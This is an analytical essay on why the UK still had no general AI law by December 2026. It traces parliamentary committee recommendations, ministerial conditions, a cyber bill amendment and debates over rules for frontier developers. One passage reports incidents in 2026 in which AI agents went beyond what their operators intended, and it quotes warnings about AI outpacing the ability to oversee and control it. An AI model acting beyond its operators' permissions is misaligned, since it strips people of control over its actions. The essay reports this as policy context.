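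### The conditions of February 2024

By February ministers had become less definite about the duty. In its consultation response the government still anticipated a due-regard duty after a trial period, but it also said that it would "evaluate whether it is necessary and effective", and that for now it preferred the flexibility of having no statute. Ministers were more definite about a new proposal for a different kind of law, which would place binding requirements on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models.

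Ministers explained the reason with another invented hiring case. An accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool that a British supplier built on a foreign company's foundation model. The model was trained on biased employment data, and the tool rejects a suitable candidate, Ms Smith, who brings a discrimination claim. Under equality law, the accountancy firm will usually be responsible, although it knows least about the model and can do least to correct it. The government acknowledged that many regulators could struggle to enforce existing rules against the developers of such models.

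This gap was more serious than the one the committee's short bill would have filled. A regulator that had considered all five principles might still have no power over the foreign developer. The government suggested that new rules could require developers to disclose information about their training data, manage risks or meet standards of corporate governance. It would choose which models to cover partly by the computing power used to train them and partly by tests of what they could do.

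But ministers would consider such a law only if several conditions held together:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- they had found measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- they were not sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- they were confident that binding rules would reduce risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition.

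Each condition is sensible enough, but together they put nearly all the burden of proof on those who wanted a law, and ministers did not say what evidence would satisfy them or who would judge it. Ministers had also partly met two of the conditions themselves, by accepting that existing law might not deal effectively with the risks of these models and that competition between companies could conflict with the public good. They promised to consult experts in the summer and to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of 2024, by which time they would probably have had to fight an election.

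## Was the committee right about the cost of waiting?

In August 2023 the committee forecast that if ministers missed the next session of Parliament, Britain was unlikely to have an AI law until late 2025. That was too optimistic, as there was still no general AI law in early December 2026 and ministers had no timetable for one. The committee's other forecast, that the EU's rules would become the standard by default, is harder to judge because the evidence is thin. The committee had asked for a law that put a light duty on regulators, but by late 2026 ministers and MPs were mostly arguing about rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

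### From a bill to a test

The committee itself had stopped asking for an immediate bill by its final report in May 2024. It said the next government should "stand ready" to legislate if the current approach proved "insufficient to address current and potential future harms". The current approach meant the regulators' own work, existing law and the voluntary commitments of leading developers.

The committee added two safeguards against the government putting off legislation indefinitely. It said ministers should say what would trigger a decision to legislate, such as a model's performance or the computing power used to train it. They should then report to Parliament every quarter on how well their approach was working, how the technology had changed and whether it had reached the triggers.

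The election explains part of this change. Parliament was about to dissolve, and the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's press notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, addressed the report's recommendations to whoever governed next. But the election does not explain the "if", because the same report told the next government to bring forward any law needed to close gaps in regulators' powers as soon as possible after the vote. The committee could have asked for the due-regard duty in the same way, but it recounted the duty's history and left the duty out of its recommendations on legislation.

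So the committee retreated between 2023, when it wanted the duty before anyone knew whether the voluntary version worked, and 2024, when it wanted evidence of failure first, which is roughly what ministers had always said. In its press notice, the committee called the sectoral approach right, so it had not lost faith in the whole plan, though *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, a law firm's article, suggested that the committee thought the government's approach was unravelling.

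The new test was still better than the conditions ministers had set in February 2024, because the government would have had to publish the criteria and check them every quarter. But the triggers the committee suggested do not match the harms it wanted to catch. Software that rejects women for engineering jobs may need very little computing power and do badly on every test of advanced ability. A government could report each quarter that no model had met the triggers while ordinary systems went on discriminating. Ministers would also have been assessing their own policy, although regular reports would have given MPs something to question them about.

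### No law before late 2025

Labour won the election in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, the new government said it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation" but listed no AI bill. In January 2025, ministers replied to the committee, agreeing that AI-specific legislation was needed but saying they planned to consult on it first.

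The consultation kept slipping. The witness who complained to a parliamentary committee in October 2025 about regulators' resources also repeated a rumour that ministers had delayed it into the new year. According to UK Parliament, the witness said the government had described the bill's subject as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness expected the bill to be too narrow to deal with recent systems such as ChatGPT.

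In January 2026, with the session nearly over, a speaker in a Lords debate said the government had "stalled" and that companies were preparing for potentially heavy-handed rules without knowing what they would be (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A firm that expects a law but cannot see a draft faces some of the uncertainty of regulation without any guidance. Ministers had tended to overlook this cost of waiting when they warned that legislation might discourage investment.

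The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill either. In a Lords debate on 4 June (also on Parallel Parliament), one speaker attacked the government's "wait-and-see, voluntary, partial, piecemeal approach" and called for a cross-sector bill based on principles. That proposal is closer to what Clark's committee wanted in 2023 than to anything Labour had promised.

The committee was therefore right about the date as a minimum, but less right about the cause. It blamed the parliamentary calendar, which explains the first part of the delay. Even a bill introduced in November 2023 might not have passed in time, because Sunak called the election for July 2024 and cut the session short. Of the two large bills DSIT had before Parliament that autumn, the one on digital markets became law in the session's last days, but the one on data protection did not pass.

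After July 2024, a lack of parliamentary time was no longer much of an excuse. Labour had a large majority and a session of about 22 months, nearly twice the year that Donelan had said an average bill takes. But it had not settled on a policy. As late as October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government still struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

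### The EU's rules as the default

The committee had moved away from its second forecast by May 2024. Nine months after warning that the EU's AI Act could become the de facto standard, it wrote that there was "not an emerging international standard on regulation". It thought critics were right to call the EU's approach prescriptive, and that Britain was "entitled to pursue its own, distinct approach".

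The evidence since then is mixed. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how a developer can comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign. The companies that signed sell largely the same models in Britain, so British customers may benefit from testing and paperwork done for the EU. For these few developers, the committee's forecast looks reasonable.

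The committee's argument looks weaker for ordinary business software. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, which include recruitment, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for recruitment, after companies and some governments complained that the necessary technical standards were not ready. Businesses are unlikely to have widely adopted rules that the Commission itself wants to delay.

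The timing of model releases also provides some indirect evidence. The opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. If developers built everything to the EU's rules and sold it everywhere, Britain and the EU should get new models at about the same time. The difference suggests that developers treat the two markets separately for some releases.

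None of this shows what most British firms do. To test the forecast properly, someone would have to ask companies that sell only in Britain whether they keep records and check for bias as EU law requires, or find out whether firms that sell in both Britain and the EU give British customers the same product. Release dates are a poor substitute for this evidence. The forecast may still prove right, but the committee would have been unwise to base its case for a bill on it, and its final report no longer did.

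### From regulators to developers

Ministers had first suggested binding rules for developers in February 2024, and Labour's promise consisted entirely of such rules. They would impose requirements on a company like OpenAI before or after it released a model, unlike the due-regard duty that Clark had pressed Donelan to enact.

The events of 2026 made rules of this kind seem more urgent. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September about several incidents that summer in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had gone beyond what their operators intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (the renamed AI Safety Institute) had all reported cases. The institute had also found that the length of hacking and other cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since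 late 2024. Over a year and a half, that rate gives

2^(18 ÷ 5) ≈ 12

so the tasks would have become about twelve times as long, and the newest models were improving faster still.

Clark's committee had wanted ministers to turn this sort of measurement into a trigger. If ministers had named a figure in 2024, MPs could have checked whether the models had passed it. Without one, ministers had to decide what level was too high amid a series of alarming incidents.

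The government came close to accepting that the voluntary approach had failed the committee's test. On 12 October, Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*) told MPs that government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own systems. In a speech the same day, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). But he put more weight on expertise than on legislation, and compared the AI Security Institute to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He said earlier factory laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them.

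The comparison is good, but it does not fully support his argument. The Act of Parliament that created the inspectors gave them the right to enter a mill without its owner's consent. The AI Security Institute had over a hundred specialists but no equivalent right of access. In May 2024, Clark's committee had called reports that the institute was having trouble getting access to unreleased models "a major concern".

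### The cyber bill

Ministers found they could legislate more quickly by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament, than by introducing a new bill. The cyber bill covers the computer systems of essential services such as energy. In early September, Howse reported that ministers were separately exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious risks to national security (*UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*, 2026). On 12 October, Narayan said the government would consider how the cyber bill could better protect essential services. The government tabled an amendment a week later.

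According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (the detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow. The amendment would therefore give ministers powers to make rules later, and most of what it required of companies would depend on those rules.

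Smith, who opposed the bill, thought those powers very broad. On her reading, the government could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise them if they refused. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, even an "open-weight" one that anybody can download and run. Ministers described narrower powers, focused on cyber incidents. Both descriptions may be accurate, since ministers may intend to use broad powers sparingly.

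Smith's better complaint was that ministers introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, which she expected would leave MPs and peers only one real chance to examine it. The committee did not foresee this effect of waiting. Parliament could have spent weeks in 2023 on a short bill that did very little, but it had much less time in 2026 for a clause that might do a great deal. The bill containing the clause had still not become law at the start of December.

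### Guardrails for growth

Another group of MPs had meanwhile taken up the argument for a law. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. This committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, had been the Business and Trade Committee until that summer, as its July transcript *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) shows, and was not a continuation of Clark's. The government then reorganised its departments and disbanded DSIT, as Saran's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (2026) reported the same month. None of the eleven members of Byrne's committee had sat on Clark's when it published its final report. Seven of them were Labour, so Byrne's committee, like Clark's, had a majority from the governing party and criticised the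 government anyway.

Byrne's committee worked much faster than Clark's. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced a long-term inquiry in October, after a first hearing with former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic and then representatives of those companies, Meta and Google DeepMind. The committee approved its report four weeks after that hearing.

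Most of the ten gaps concern what the government can find out about a model and what it can do in response. Nobody had defined which harms were unacceptable or how much risk was too much. The AI Security Institute had no legal right to see a model. Companies did not have to report serious incidents, produce evidence of safety before release, or let independent experts check their safety claims. There were too few controls on how companies trained, contained and used models internally before release. The government could not order a company to restrict or stop deploying a model, and there were not enough safeguards on irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. Arrangements for liability and redress were weak, and so was protection for whistleblowers.

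The first of these gaps means that the published triggers Clark's committee had asked for in 2024 still did not exist. The due-regard duty would not have closed any of the ten gaps.

Byrne's committee wanted targeted laws and regulation for known risks, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. The duty to prevent harm is the biggest departure from 2023. It would fall on the company instead of the regulator, and a company could breach it.

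That proposal is much stronger than Clark's and much harder to draft. A general-purpose model has many uses, and its developer cannot prevent all the harm that other people do with it. Someone would have to decide how much prevention is enough, which is presumably why Byrne's committee lists the missing definitions first. It also acknowledged that American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British courts.

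Rules for the most powerful models would not necessarily help with the everyday uses of AI that had concerned Clark's committee. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights had argued that large developers were too free to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Ministers had illustrated the same problem in 2024 with the example of an accountancy firm and a biased hiring tool. The Joint Committee too wanted a dedicated law. In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators.

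### Agreement abroad first

Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, gave the fullest answer of any minister on 30 November, in the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026). He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute stressed its uncertainty. He then set out four principles: people should stay in control of AI, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should be used for good.

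Byrne replied that these echoed his committee's report, and he made the same point in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The two men agreed on much of what companies should do and differed mainly over when to make it law. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety by November 2027. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner, and that the cyber bill did not fully deal with the wider problems.

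Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave a blunter reason on 6 December, warning that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). He told the BBC that the law "would be counterproductive" if that happened (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He pointed out that the most advanced models appear first in the US and then, after a delay, in China.

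Reynolds is right that Britain cannot control how an American company trains a model in America. It can set conditions for selling the model in Britain, as the EU does, but the company might then decide that the British market is not worth the trouble. The release figures that Smith cites suggest that this risk is real but modest. Britain had delays on 7% of releases even without an AI Act. The EU's rate was four percentage points higher, and its other digital laws might account for some of that difference. A harsher law than the EU's could do more damage.

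Ministers were also not quite consistent, since in October they had sought powers that, at least on Smith's reading, covered foreign developers. A week before Reynolds spoke, Burnham had told MPs that some people in the AI companies thought intervention was needed, which makes it less likely that every company would respond to a moderate law by leaving. Reynolds's argument also does not apply to the duty that Clark's committee first asked for, since no developer would withhold a model from Britain because the Equality and Human Rights Commission had to consider five principles.

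Clark's committee doubted in May 2024 that a global regime for AI was realistic or even desirable. Burnham's plan depends on the US and China agreeing to at least the outline of one within a year. Even if they do, ministers would have to turn it into a British bill. On Donelan's estimate, a bill introduced at the start of 2028 would become law around the beginning of 2029. The next general election is due by August 2029.
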